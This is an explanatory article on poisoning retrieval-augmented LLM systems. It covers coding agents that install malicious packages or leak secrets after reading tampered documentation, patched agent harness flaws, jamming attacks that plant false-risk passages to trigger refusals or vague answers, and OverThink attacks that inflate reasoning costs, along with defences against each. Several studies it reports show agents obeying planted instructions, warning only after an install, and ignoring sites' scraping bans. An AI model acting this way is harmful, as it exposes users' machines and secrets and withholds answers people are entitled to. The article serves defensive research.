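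The plain RAG systems had no tools, so the tests on them had a milder goal, which was to make the model answer "Yes" to whatever the user asked. Across open models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Vicuna families, a single planted document often achieved this for more than half of the questions, and in some collections for all of them. These tests measure only the first of the four events.

Some of the conditions favoured the attacker. Each email targeted a question that the attacker knew in advance, and the attacker could query the embedding model that the victim used. The agents ran code without human approval. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may behave differently.

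### When a person runs the command

An assistant with no tools can still cause a harmful command to run if a person copies it from the answer and executes it. The person's actions replace the second and third events in the table. The command runs with that person's permissions, which on a developer's laptop usually give access to nearly everything.

Ye, Su and Qian (2025), in *ImportSnare*, studied attacks on programming assistants that look up documentation before they write code. Most programs depend on packages, ready-made pieces of code that developers download from public registries such as PyPI, where almost anyone can publish. The attacker publishes a malicious package and plants documentation that recommends it. When a programmer asks for help with, say, drawing a chart, the assistant retrieves this documentation and writes code that uses the attacker's package. The programmer runs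 the code, gets an error about a missing package and installs it.

For the popular charting libraries matplotlib and seaborn, the assistants recommended the attacker's package more than 50% of the time. Some attacks succeeded when only 0.01% of the document collection was poisoned.

Without retrieved documents, an attacker would struggle to get a model to recommend a malicious package. Ye and colleagues asked two models 100 times each to complete a line of code that loads a machine-learning package. DeepSeek-V3 chose scikit-learn every time and GPT-4o chose it 98 times. Models without retrieval recommend packages that are already popular, so an unknown malicious package gets almost no exposure. Retrieval weakens this accidental protection because developers add retrieval so that the model will use information it did not learn in training.

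The 50% figure covers only what the assistant wrote. Ye and colleagues assume that victims don't know the official package names, paste in the suggested code, and install any missing packages without inspecting them. Some people certainly behave this way. Bagmar and Saraf cite an earlier measurement of 45,334 installations of deliberately misspelled packages in two weeks, long before coding agents existed. But that count has no denominator, and it doesn't show what share of programmers would install an unfamiliar package because an assistant suggested it.

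Xu and colleagues group ImportSnare with an attack that plants poisoned code examples so that the assistant copies unsafe code rather than an unsafe dependency. They also list RAG-Pull, which shifts the user's query vector towards code the attacker has chosen, making the retriever more likely to return it.

### Coding agents that follow poisoned instructions

A coding agent installs packages without the pause in which a programmer might notice an odd package name. When it is asked to set up a project, it reads the README file, works out what the project needs and installs it. Installing a package can run that package's code immediately. A poisoned passage in the project's files is also almost certain to be retrieved, because the user has told the agent to read them.

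Bagmar and Saraf tested how coding agents respond to tampered setup documentation. They ran nine combinations of harness and model on twelve scenarios, using Claude Code, Copilot CLI, Codex CLI and Cursor. Every agent got the same plain request to set up the project, with no hint about security. A run counted as a catch only if the agent avoided or flagged the problem before installing anything.

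The agents caught obvious misspellings of package names in nearly every run. Names that differed from a real package's only in punctuation were harder to catch, and Cursor installed the wrong package in 28 of 30 runs.

The agents were much worse at noticing a wrong source. When the documentation pointed to an untrusted package server at a local address, Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code caught it in all ten runs, and no other combination of model and agent caught it in more than three. Bagmar and Saraf think this is because many companies legitimately run their own package servers, so such an instruction looks normal. When a project specified an old version of a package with a published security flaw, no agent declined it in 270 runs, although the models could describe those flaws when asked directly.

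Every agent behaved well in every run of one scenario, in which the suggestion to install a package appeared in an error message from the program. The agents treated this suggestion with suspicion, but they were far less suspicious of similar suggestions in the project's own documentation.

The harness made as much difference as the model. Opus caught the local package server in 10 of 10 runs in Claude Code but in 9 of 30 in Copilot CLI, with identical project files. When the server was at an outside web address, Copilot CLI did better. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught it in 10 of 10 runs there and in 0 of 10 in Claude Code. Bagmar and Saraf credit the first result to a checkpoint before each command in Claude Code and the second to security guidance in Copilot CLI's standing instructions. The comparison shows that something in the harness matters, but not which part, because the two products differ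 in many ways.

Zhu and colleagues held the planted code fixed and varied the user's request. Their main experiment was 1,920 runs of OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.4. They counted an attack as successful only if a secret they had placed in the project reached a mock server, so their figures cover all four events.

| Task given to the agent | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Run the tests | 45.5% |
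| Install and build the project | 24.9% |
| Add a requested feature | 14.8% |
| Fix a reported bug | 8.6% |

The agent also warned the user less often when running tests than when installing. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to the agent treating configuration files as something to examine during installation, but test files as something to execute. Other combinations, including Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6, showed the same pattern, though Claude Code had the lowest rates overall.

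Very short, vague requests lowered the attack's success rate by 4.8 percentage points. Zhu and colleagues give two conflicting explanations, first that the agent explores more and finds the planted code, and later that it does less and never reaches it. Their worked example supports the second. In that project the agent made 37 tool calls instead of 52 and ran two test commands instead of six, so it tested the project less thoroughly but also never reached the planted file.

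In both studies, warnings often came too late. Bagmar and Saraf recorded 91 installations of packages with the wrong name. The agent flagged 68 of them after installation, when the package's code would already have run. Zhu and colleagues found that adding security rules to the agent's instructions produced more warnings but did not clearly reduce successful attacks.

### Flaws that vendors have patched

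In those experiments, the agents used their tools as the developers intended. Attackers can also exploit bugs in the harness, which let planted text skip the third event.

Cursor, a popular code editor with a built-in agent, had such a bug in 2025. MITRE's official record of the flaw, *Cursor Agent is vulnerable to prompt injection via MCP Special Files* (2025), rates its severity 8.6 out of 10. Cursor asked permission for some sensitive file changes but not for others, so an indirect prompt injection could lead to code running on the user's computer without the user's approval. Version 1.3.9 fixed the flaw. CyberScoop reports that AimLabs, which also discovered EchoLeak, found it, and that the danger arose when the agent fetched data through connected services such as Slack and GitHub, where outsiders can often post. The record listed no known exploitation when the flaw became public in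 August 2025.

Microsoft (2026) disclosed two flaws in Semantic Kernel, its open-source framework for building agents. One was in the framework's retrieval code. If an agent used the in-memory document store for search with default settings, someone who could influence the agent's inputs could run code on the machine hosting it. Microsoft demonstrated this with a crafted prompt rather than a planted document, but instructions injected through retrieved text could influence the agent's inputs in the same way. Upgrading the Python package to version 1.39.4 or later removes the flaw.

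The other flaw let an agent write files from an isolated cloud environment onto the host machine, and so run code there. A developer had mistakenly made an internal file-transfer function available to the model. Microsoft fixed the flaw in version 1.71.0 of the .NET package by removing the model's access to the function and restricting where the function can write.

Kiro, a coding editor from Amazon Web Services (AWS), had a similar problem. AWS (2026) warned that crafted instructions could make Kiro run arbitrary commands, and fixed the flaw in version 0.11. *AWS Kiro Flaw Turned Hidden Web Text Into Code Execution* (Smith, 2026) describes research in which the instructions were hidden on a web page that Kiro fetched, though that may have been a separate flaw.

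Patches of this kind add a missing check, but they don't stop an agent from running the wrong command when it has permission to run it.

### Controls on what an agent can do

Microsoft advises assuming that an attacker controls anything the model can pass to a tool. A developer who accepts this will limit what can happen after the model writes its output, whatever that output is, rather than relying on the model's judgement alone.

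The simplest limit is least privilege, which means giving an agent only the tools and access rights that its job requires. Chang and colleagues' agent answered questions about email, but it could also run Python. Without that tool, the key-stealing script could not have run under either model, however many agents were used. Removing the tool would also prevent the agent from doing calculations or converting files, which would matter little for many email assistants.

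Least privilege helps less when the job requires the tool that could be misused. An assistant that answers email has to be able to send it, and GPT-4o misused that ability in more than nine runs out of ten. A developer can still narrow the tool, for example by letting the agent reply only to people already in a conversation, or only save drafts for the user to send. Each restriction blocks some legitimate requests, such as sending a user's new address to all her contacts.

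Sandboxing confines the agent's commands to an isolated environment, which protects the rest of the machine but not what is inside the sandbox. Zhu and colleagues ran all their agents in sealed containers, which kept the researchers' computers safe, but the planted code still found the secret inside the container and sent it to the mock server there. A sandbox for real work should therefore hold as few credentials as possible and have restricted network access. Cutting off the network entirely would stop most data theft, but it would also stop the agent from downloading packages, which is usually necessary to set up a project. Allowing connections only to approved package servers is a reasonable compromise for most teams, although a malicious package on an approved public registry would still get in.

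Useful sandboxes also need ways to move files in and out. The second Semantic Kernel flaw was in one of these, but the isolation itself did not fail.

Many products ask the user to confirm an action before the agent takes it. This can work well when confirmations are rare and the request is clear, as with a payment. Coding agents take too many actions for confirmations to stay rare. In an example from Zhu and colleagues, the agent made 52 tool calls on a single task, and the developer would have been interrupted each time if every call had needed confirmation. People who face that many requests start approving them without reading them. *Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?* (2026) describes how a user could approve a malicious command this way when it appears in a long queue of file edits.

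Some harnesses interrupt the user less often by remembering an approval, but an attacker can then exploit a permission the user gave for something else. The same paper mentions an attack on Cursor that kept working after the user had approved a configuration once. Other harnesses don't ask for approval of commands that seem harmless. AWS's *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025) acknowledged prompt-injection issues involving file search and display commands that could run without confirmation.

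The approval prompt may also fail to reach a person. Release 1.28.0 of Kiro's command-line version fixed a flaw through which text fed into the program could count as the user's approval (AWS, 2026). Even an attentive user can judge only what the prompt displays, and a request to run the project's tests doesn't show that somebody has altered one of the test files.

It is unclear how many attacks confirmation stops in practice. Zhu and colleagues ran their agents without human approval, and Bagmar and Saraf ran three of their four harnesses in modes that execute commands without confirmation.

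Bagmar and Saraf built an automatic check that verifies each package's name, source and version before installation, and they report that it closes most of the gap. Instructions to the model worked against some dangers but not others. Across three OpenAI models, increasingly specific security prompts raised detection of a hidden package source from 0% to 93%, but had no effect on detection of versions with known flaws, which the prompts did not mention. A separate instruction to check versions raised Sonnet's refusals from two in ten to ten in ten. A prompt can therefore work very well if its author has anticipated the right danger. The pre-install check is similarly limited because it covers only packages and would not detect malicious code in a project's own tests.

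Stricter checking can cause false alarms. The agents raised none on Bagmar and Saraf's harmless projects, but they had no added defence, and the projects were few and simple. Companies that run their own package servers would probably see some false alarms, and would need to register those servers first. Zhu and colleagues warn that checking every action thoroughly would slow agents down, but they don't say by how much. They recommend light checks for routine edits and a stricter review before an agent runs configuration or test files. They also want a warning to block the action automatically, which would deal with agents that raise the alarm after the installation.

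A more ambitious approach separates untrusted content from the component that chooses actions. One part of the system plans the steps from the user's request alone. Another reads the retrieved text and can return information, such as a date or a summary, but cannot choose tools. A planted instruction therefore cannot directly add a step to the plan. Zhu and colleagues name three similar designs but did not test them on poisoned projects. CaMeL and FIDES constrain the order of actions, while PFI isolates the processing of untrusted content.

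Dividing the work among several agents does not achieve this separation by itself. In Chang and colleagues' team of agents, the agent that ran the code never saw the poisoned email, and the attack succeeded far more often. That agent had no record that the code had come from a stranger's message. To separate content properly, a system has to keep a record of where text came from as it passes from one component to the next, and check that record before acting.

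The approach also makes agents somewhat less useful, because in some jobs the retrieved text is supposed to decide what happens next. An agent that sets up an unfamiliar project can't plan its steps before reading the README that lists them, whereas an assistant that summarises expenses policies can plan without reading the policies. For work like project setup, developers still depend on checking the packages and limiting what the commands can access.

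## How can a poisoned passage make a system refuse to answer?

An attacker who wants to hide something may only need to make the system decline the question, which is the aim of jamming. This doesn't require a fake website, an agent with dangerous tools or a convincing false answer.

### Who gains from a refusal

Suppose a travel agency overcharges the invented company, and several employees have complained in support tickets. A manager who is about to renew the agency's contract asks the assistant what complaints there have been. The agency can also open tickets, and it has planted one that makes the assistant reply that it doesn't have enough information. The complaints are still in the corpus, and the retriever may have returned four of them, but the manager never hears about them and renews the contract.

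Shafran and colleagues give similar motives. A business owner might want to keep bad reviews out of AI summaries, and someone with a criminal record might want search assistants not to mention it. They also mention legal review and regulatory compliance, where people use RAG to look for damaging facts in large sets of documents. The attacker can't delete the documents that contain the answer, so they try to stop the system from using them.

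A false answer could also hide the complaints, but it would be riskier. If the assistant claimed that nobody had complained, a single ticket would prove it wrong. A refusal makes no claim about the agency that someone could fact-check.

Refusals also look ordinary, because systems often decline harmless questions. In Shafran and colleagues' tests, Gemini 1.5 Pro refused to say where *Sex and the City* takes place, even without an attack, because the question triggered a filter for sexually explicit content.

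Missing information is probably a much more common reason for a refusal than poisoning. *When Safety Becomes a Vulnerability* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the success rate of a newer jamming attack both with and without the questions that the system had already failed to answer before the attack. The difference implies that, with a clean corpus, the system left unanswered about 25% of questions from MS MARCO (a collection of web search queries), about 45% from Natural Questions and roughly 70% from HotpotQA. The prompt told the model to say that it didn't know when the passages lacked an answer, which is common practice. Someone who uses such a system every day would have little reason to suspect an attack when it refuses another question.

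### One planted document per question

The main study of jamming is a 2024 paper by Shafran and colleagues. They took 100 questions each from Natural Questions and MS MARCO and planted one document for each question. The systems used either GTR-base or Contriever to retrieve five passages, so a planted document usually competed with four genuine ones. The attacker tried to make the system refuse on the grounds that it lacked information, that an answer might be harmful, or that an answer might be false or misleading.

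A question counted as jammed only if the system answered it from the clean corpus, rightly or wrongly, and stopped answering it after the poisoned document was added. GPT-4 Turbo judged whether each reply was an answer, because comparing the wording automatically was unreliable. For example, when Llama-2-7B declined to say how many seasons the television series *Goliath* has, its long, apologetic refusal had a similarity of 0.78 to its normal answer and only 0.34 to the attacker's target refusal.

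The retriever returned more than 97% of the planted documents for the questions they targeted, and never returned one for a different question. Documents that contained no instructions made the system refuse to answer between 28% and 73% of answerable questions. Each model's average below covers twelve combinations of dataset, retriever and intended refusal.

| Model | Lowest rate | Average | Highest rate |
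|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 58% | 65% | 72% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44% | 58% | 73% |
| Llama-2-13B | 51% | 55% | 60% |
| Vicuna-7B | 41% | 46% | 54% |
| Vicuna-13B | 31% | 40% | 50% |
| Mistral-7B | 28% | 36% | 45% |

Documents with an explicit instruction to refuse jammed 90% of questions in some tests on Natural Questions, but on MS MARCO they mostly did worse than the content-only documents. Fluent documents written by another language model, usually without instructions, jammed at most 53% of questions. The effective content-only documents read like gibberish, which makes them easier to filter out.

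All six models are small and very old, so these rates are weak evidence about current products. The attacker also had large advantages. Each planted document targeted the exact wording of its question, and when Shafran and colleagues reworded the questions, the documents jammed at most 16% of them. The attacker could also query the system repeatedly while editing the document. When Li and colleagues repeated the attack, it took about 3,900 model calls per question, which a company might well notice.

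The documents also transferred poorly to other models. When Shafran and colleagues tried them on a different small model, the documents jammed between 0% and 19% of questions. On eight larger models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, they jammed at most 13%. An attacker who doesn't know which model a company uses, and can't test the document on it, would therefore usually fail.

Tuning documents directly against larger models worked somewhat better. In a small test of ten questions per model, the attack blocked answers to three questions on GPT-4o-mini, three on Gemini 1.5 Flash and one on GPT-4o. Li and colleagues got broadly similar results on GPT-5.2. The attack succeeded for 20% to 25% of questions, although the retriever returned the planted document for about 90% or more.

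### Does safety training create the weakness?

Developers train models to decline harmful requests and to withhold answers that might mislead. Shafran and colleagues argue that jamming can exploit this training. An attacker who wants a refusal only has to trigger behaviour the model already has, rather than overcome it as someone seeking instructions for a weapon must.

To support this, they compared their results with DecodingTrust, a benchmark of model safety. Llama-2-7B had the best overall score and was the least likely to produce toxic text, but it was also the easiest to jam. This comparison covers only three models, and the Mistral model in the benchmark was a different version from the one they attacked.

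The jamming paper describes three other safety benchmarks as unrelated to jamming, but two of them seem to support its case that safer models are easier to jam. ALERT ranks Llama-2-7B as the safest of the three models, followed by Vicuna-7B and then Mistral, which is also the order from most to least jammed. SALAD-Bench ranks the Llama models above Vicuna and Mistral, which also matches the table above. Some SafetyBench evaluations contradict this pattern. These models differ in many ways besides safety training, so a few rankings can't separate its effect from those of the other differences.

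One of their results fits poorly with the argument that safety training is the main cause. If it were, aiming for a safety refusal should work better than aiming for "not enough information", but the success rates were similar. Averaged over all models and settings, the safety refusal succeeded for 51% of questions, the lack-of-information refusal for 50% and the refusal to mislead for 48%. The comparison is rough because systems often gave a different refusal from the one the attacker wanted.

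Li and colleagues make a stronger case with planted passages that contain no instructions. Each passage surrounds an ordinary question with a false but plausible risk, such as a danger to health, discrimination or a legal restriction, so that answering looks irresponsible. The attacker tunes the passage on a model they can access, then plants it unchanged in a system they have never queried.

The tests covered nine models and used 200 questions from each of three datasets, leaving out the questions that a model failed to answer without an attack. The results for GPT-5.2 depended heavily on the type of planted text.

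| Planted text | Natural Questions | MS MARCO | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| An openly harmful request | 5.6% | 2.0% | 4.6% |
| Text tuned by Shafran and colleagues' method | 21.5% | 19.5% | 25.2% |
| A safety warning with an instruction to refuse | 25.0% | 8.5% | 87.7% |
| A false risk with no instruction | 76.3% | 68.5% | 94.5% |

GPT-5.2 nearly always ignored the harmful request. It often obeyed the instruction inside a safety warning, whose low rates on the first two datasets come mostly from retrieval: the retriever returned that text for only 36% and 16% of questions. Once the retriever had returned a false-risk passage, GPT-5.2 refused more than nine times in ten. (The 94.5% figure for HotpotQA rests on only about 65 questions, because the system couldn't answer the others to begin with.)

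Across the nine models, the false-risk passages blocked between 46% and 94.5% of questions. They also transferred to other models far better than the older documents did. On Natural Questions, passages tuned on the small Llama-3-8B blocked 78% of questions on that model and 83% on GPT-5.2.

Li and colleagues argue that a passage that triggers a refusal in one model tends to trigger it in others because developers train their models to avoid similar risks, which they call "alignment homogeneity". They checked whether different models refused the same questions. Agreement between pairs of models averaged 0.25, on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. When they shuffled the results at random, 95% of the averages fell between −0.02 and 0.02. The pattern also held across developers, and shared vocabulary in the questions and passages did not explain it.

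They also tested whether the models had simply lacked evidence. GPT-5.2 still refused 78% of the Natural Questions queries when all the correct passages were added to the prompt, which is good evidence that the planted passage did more than push the right answer out of the results. In another test, they removed the prompt line that prescribed the reply "I don't know", and 206 of 212 such replies became explicit refusals. They read this as a sign that the models had been acting protectively all along. That is plausible, but a model that lacked evidence would also have had to decline in other words without the set phrase.

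These results don't isolate the effect of safety training, because all nine models had been through it. The models might refuse the same questions because some of the planted passages are more convincing than others. A careful archivist with no safety training would also hesitate to release a file after reading a realistic notice that a court had sealed it.

Researchers could test the safety explanation directly by training two versions of one base model to answer questions, using safety examples for only one of them. If the false-risk passages blocked both versions equally often, the explanation would be wrong. Researchers could also suppress the internal activity that accompanies refusals. Li and colleagues found that their passages moved this activity towards refusal in five open models, but that is a correlation. If suppressing the activity didn't change the blocking rate, that would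 also count against the explanation.

The evidence is mixed on whether making a model more cautious makes it easier to jam. When Li and colleagues switched to a more safety-focused prompt, the attack's success rate on Natural Questions rose for four models and fell for five. It went from 62% to 81% on Llama-3-8B but from 69% to 57% on Qwen3.5-35B, though they emphasise the increases.

Safety training probably contributes to the problem, since it teaches models to refuse requests that carry certain risks. But the attack also works only if the model treats a stranger's claim that such a risk exists as true. Weakening the training would be a poor remedy because it would make the model more willing to answer requests that really are dangerous.

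It would be better to make the model more sceptical about where a warning comes from. Li and colleagues counted 508 of their 600 questions as far from any sensitive subject. A system could judge the risk of a question before it retrieves anything, then treat a sudden warning about a harmless question as suspect. This would sometimes go wrong, because a retrieved document can contain a good reason to refuse, such as a witness's private address.

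### Soft failures

An attacker can also make a system useless without making it refuse. In a soft failure, the reply is fluent and on topic but too vague or hedged to help. The assistant might tell the manager that feedback on the travel agency varies, that sources differ in their criteria and that more context is needed. The manager learns no more than they would from a refusal, and is less likely to notice that anything is missing.

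*Beyond Explicit Refusals* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) presents DEJA, an attack designed to produce such replies, again with one planted document per question. The researchers needed a finer measure than whether the system answered or refused, so they used GPT-4.1 mini to score each reply from 1 to 5, based on whether it resolves the question, how specific its facts are and how much of it is useful information rather than padding.

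| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 4.0–5.0 | Answers the question, perhaps with some padding |
| 3.6–3.9 | Gives relevant background but lacks important details |
| 2.0–3.5 | Soft failure: fluent and relevant, but avoids the key facts |
| 1.0–1.9 | Hard failure: refuses or reports a lack of information |

The experiments used up to 100 questions from each of three datasets, keeping only those that the clean system answered with a score of at least 4.0. During the attack, the system retrieved one extra passage so that the planted document didn't push out a genuine one. With the GTR-base retriever, soft-failure rates across Llama-2-7B, Llama-2-13B and Mistral-7B were 82% to 92% on Natural Questions, 94% to 98% on FiQA (questions about finance) and 80% to 82% on HotpotQA. Hard failures stayed below 15%.

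In one example, the reply still mentions the correct answer, Bass Lake, and would pass a keyword check for it, but buries it among invented alternatives and supposed inconsistencies in the records. It scored 2.8, compared with 5.0 for the normal reply.

These figures depend on the judge. When Zhang and colleagues compared different judge models on the same task, the rate ranged from 81% to 91%. Four graduate students also scored 50 replies per dataset, and their soft-failure rates were within 2.5 percentage points of the machine judge's. Some replies would probably also drop below 3.6 on a second run without an attack, because the researchers selected questions whose first reply scored well. That could account for a few percentage points, but not for rates this high.

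The main target models were old, as in the original jamming study. Documents tuned on Llama-2-7B caused soft failures for 67% of questions on GPT-4.1 mini, 71% on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 47% on Claude 3.5 Haiku, so the attack transfers fairly well. In separate tests of newer small open models on Natural Questions, the rates were 84% for Llama-3-8B but only 53% for Qwen3-4B. Zhang and colleagues blame safety training, which they say teaches models to hedge when sources conflict. If so, it is a little surprising that the Qwen models were harder to affect, since their safety training was more recent than Llama-2's. Hedging is also the right response when sources really conflict, and a model might learn it from ordinary careful writing without any safety training.

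When Zhang and colleagues ran an established refusal classifier on the replies, it missed these attacks almost completely, measuring a refusal rate of effectively zero. A company that monitored its system by counting refusals this way would have concluded that it was working normally.

### Site owners who plant refusal text

Some people put text that triggers refusals on their own websites to keep AI systems away. In *Blocking Claude*, aphyr describes adding a string of characters to every page of a personal blog in the hope of reducing spam written by language models. Anthropic had published the string so that developers could test how their software handled refusals. Claude ended the conversation when it read the string on a web page.

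Site owners ordinarily keep crawlers out with robots.txt, a file that lists which automated visitors may read a site. Anthropic runs separate bots to collect training data, support web search and fetch pages at a user's request, and it explains how site owners can set preferences for them. *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens* (2026) gives privacy and legal concerns as reasons owners opt out.

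AI agents can ignore a website's ban on scraping. *ScrapeBench* (2026) tested six agents on 1,626 websites that explicitly prohibit it. When the request didn't mention the law, five agents almost never complied with the ban, and the sixth, Grok, complied 11% of the time. Strong legal warnings in the prompt greatly increased compliance, but the user has to write them because the site owner can't. Site owners whose bans are ignored therefore have some reason to try stronger measures.

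When refusal text on a site owner's page stops the model from answering, it also keeps the user from the other retrieved sources. If a user asks Claude to summarise one blog post and Claude stops, the result is much the same as if the blog had blocked the crawler. But if the user asks a medical question and the blog is one of five retrieved pages, the refusal also blocks the other four, whose authors never agreed to it.

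The refusals can also persist. *Break LLM Workflows with Claude's Refusal Magic String*, by zabuqasem, summarises Nick Frichette's work on what happened when the string got into retrieved documents, tool outputs, logs or shared chats. Chat software usually sends the earlier conversation back to the model with each new message, so the refusals continued until someone removed the string or started a new session. Until Anthropic patched this behaviour, anyone who could open a support ticket at a company that used Claude could have stopped its assistant from answering by pasting in the published string.

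Owning a text doesn't by itself make such a block legitimate. A malware author writes the whole file, just as a blogger writes a whole page, but nobody would call it content protection when the malware blocks a scanner. In 2026, security researchers found malware containing text meant to make AI scanners refuse to analyse it. JFrog's *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away* explains that a scanner which stops at this text may never reach the malicious code further down. Schneier (2026) writes in *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* that the trick works on weak systems that hand the file straight to a language model, while conventional detection methods still catch the malware.

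It is more useful to separate access control from jamming by what the text blocks. Text that only keeps an AI system from using the owner's page is a form of access control. If it also stops the system from answering a question that other sources could answer, it is jamming, even if the owner only wanted privacy. By this standard, aphyr's string was access control or jamming depending on what the user had asked. Site owners can reasonably object that this leaves them with only robots.txt, a request that many agents ignore. Their objection is a good argument for making agents respect it.

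Developers could resolve much of the dispute by having the system drop a page that causes a refusal, tell the user it did so, and answer from the rest. The blogger would get the exclusion they wanted. The travel agency would lose, because the assistant would discard its ticket and report the complaints.

### Finding the passage behind a refusal

The easiest way to look for jamming is to watch the overall refusal rate, but this detects only large attacks. Suppose the company assistant gets 10,000 questions a month and declines about 1,000. Chance alone would move the number of refusals up or down by about 30. If employees ask about the travel agency 20 times that month and the planted ticket jams every one of those questions, refusals rise by at most 20, which is too few to stand out from the normal variation.

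Grouping refusals by subject works much better. If the assistant used to answer 18 of every 20 questions about the agency and now answers none, the change is obvious. This requires enough earlier questions on the subject for comparison, so it doesn't work for rare questions. Someone also has to rule out innocent causes, such as a model update or a deleted folder of documents.

A company can create that history for its most important questions by running a few hundred of them every night. If the system stopped answering one, the company would only need to check the documents added or changed since the previous night. Shafran and colleagues point out that attackers can often predict the wording of a question, for example when staff fill in standard questionnaires. The company can predict the wording of those questions too, so it can test them in advance.

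In its advice on malware analysis, WeLiveSecurity recommends treating a lack of AI output as a reason for further checks. For a RAG system, one such check is to ask a second model whether the retrieved passages justify the refusal. Li and colleagues tried this with GPT-5.2 as the checker, and the attack's success rate fell only from 76.3% to 75.9% on Natural Questions, from 68.5% to 66.0% on MS MARCO and from 94.5% to 93.8% on HotpotQA. The checker found a plausible reason for refusing because the planted passage had been written to supply one.

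Comparing answers with and without a suspect passage avoids this problem, because the comparison doesn't depend on how plausible the passage is. After a refusal, the system removes one passage at a time and asks the question again. If the model answers only when a particular passage is missing, that passage caused the refusal. The studies of jamming define success in nearly the same way, by whether the system answered before the passage was added, so the comparison should catch most of the attacks they counted. Li and colleagues did not test this defence, so its real success rate is uncertain.

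The cost is moderate if the system makes the comparison only after refusals. With *k* retrieved passages and a refusal rate of *r*, the average number of model calls per question is

$$1 + rk$$

so a system that fetches five passages and declines 10% of questions would make 1.5 calls per question instead of one. At the 45% refusal rate that Li and colleagues' figures imply for Natural Questions, it would make 3.25. Users would also wait longer for those replies, though many would probably prefer a slow answer to a quick refusal.

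An attacker could get around the simplest version by planting several passages, since removing one would leave the others. The system could then try answering from each passage separately, or from small groups, and look for passages that block an answer the others support. This would work less well for questions that need facts from several documents. Because replies vary from run to run, the system would also need to repeat the comparison before attributing a refusal to a passage.

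Some passages that cause refusals should be kept. A hospital's assistant might decline to suggest a drug dose because one retrieved page describes a dangerous interaction. Without that page, the assistant would answer confidently and perhaps harm a patient. The comparison identifies the cause of a refusal but doesn't show whether the refusal was right, so a person should check who wrote the passage and when before removing it. For low-risk questions, the system could answer immediately from the remaining passages and leave the review for later.

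Soft failures are harder to catch because there is no refusal to trigger the comparison. The system would have to score the usefulness of every reply, which adds at least one model call per question, and then rerun the questions that got poor replies, leaving out one passage at a time. Scoring a random sample would take less computation and would probably reveal an attack on many subjects at once. But a 1% sample would most likely include none of the 20 questions about the travel agency.

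## How can a poisoned passage make a system slow or expensive?

During a slowdown attack, an employee at the invented company who asks about a train fare still gets the right procedure, perhaps after a long wait. But the model uses far more computation to produce the answer, which increases the company's bill.

### Why reasoning models are exposed

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and providers charge for this text as output, by the token (a word or part of a word). The number of tokens depends on how hard the input seems, and in RAG other people write much of that input. According to the survey *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026), these models can produce long, repetitive reasoning even for a sum like 2 + 3, so an attacker only has to encourage an existing tendency.

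Users rarely see the extra reasoning that a poisoned passage causes. *OVERTHINK* (Kumar, Roh and colleagues, 2025) points out that OpenAI and Anthropic don't show users the reasoning tokens, so two answers that look identical can differ greatly in cost. Most users don't pay for the extra tokens either, because they have a free account or a flat subscription. The company that runs the application pays the model provider by the token. If a company runs the model on its own hardware, the extra reasoning takes up processor time and its other users wait longer.

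A slowdown attack is harder for users to notice than jamming, which produces a refusal they can report. They notice a delay at most, and refusal counts and accuracy tests both look normal. However, the extra tokens appear in the operator's usage records.

An attacker usually makes no money from slowing a system down or making it expensive to run. A competitor might do it to run up a company's costs, or a site owner might do it out of resentment toward AI crawlers. Some site owners already build pages to trap these crawlers.

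### OverThink

Kumar and colleagues first released their attack, OverThink, in February 2025. The results below come from the 2026 version. The attacker can edit something the application will read, such as a web page, a code repository or an email, but cannot change the user's question or the model. The planted text contains an unrelated problem that takes a lot of reasoning. If $\mathcal{R}(q,z)$ is the number of reasoning tokens the model uses for question *q* with retrieved text *z*, and *y* is its answer, the attacker wants altered text $z^*$ and a resulting answer $y^*$ such that

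$$\mathcal{R}(q,z^*) \gg \mathcal{R}(q,z) \quad \text{while} \quad y^* \approx y$$

They tested nine models on 100 questions each from FreshQA and SQuAD, which ask about facts in Wikipedia, and 150 from MuSR, a set of long puzzles such as murder mysteries. They put the planted text into the material supplied with each question, so the results don't account for the chance that a search would miss it. The largest increases for any model were 13 times on FreshQA, 46 times on SQuAD and 12 times on MuSR.

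| Questions | Normal reasoning tokens | Under attack | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| FreshQA | 570 | 7,150 | 13× |
| SQuAD | 160 | 7,440 | 46× |
| MuSR, murder mysteries | 1,300 | 7,710 | 6× |
| MuSR, object placement | 720 | 7,320 | 10× |
| MuSR, team allocation | 1,180 | 7,540 | 6× |

The attack added about 6,400 to 7,300 tokens whatever the question. The SQuAD multiple is so high because o1 needs hardly any reasoning for those questions. An operator pays for the added tokens, so their number is a better guide to the damage than the multiple.

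Other models were less affected. Mistral's reasoning model used about 3 times its normal tokens on FreshQA, and DeepSeek-R1 used at most about twice its normal tokens on the MuSR puzzles. An attacker doesn't always need access to the target model, since text tuned on o1 increased DeepSeek-R1's reasoning 12-fold in a separate test. Text tuned on the smaller o1-mini increased o1's reasoning only 2.9-fold.

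Answers mostly stayed as accurate as before, with exceptions such as Claude 3.7, whose accuracy on the murder mysteries fell from 80% to 66%, or about seven questions in 50. *When Reasoning Goes Astray* (2026) cites earlier evidence that longer reasoning can reduce accuracy when a model is distracted, so an attacker can't count on the answer staying correct.

Kumar and colleagues also planted text in README files, code and skill files (reusable instructions that an agent loads for a type of task). The largest increase for coding agents is 17 times in the abstract but 12.7 times in the results table, for OpenCode running Kimi K2.6 with a poisoned skill file. Codex with GPT-5.4 reached 4.3 times and Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 reached 2.8 times. The finished programs passed all their tests.

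Kumar and colleagues describe Claude Code as more robust than Codex on average. When the planted text was in README files or code, Claude Code's reasoning and other output both grew less than Codex's. But with a poisoned skill file, its other output grew from 2,495 to 10,545 tokens, a slightly larger proportional increase than Codex's, because the agents wrote extra files to solve the planted problem. An operator who tracked only reasoning would have missed most of the extra tokens.

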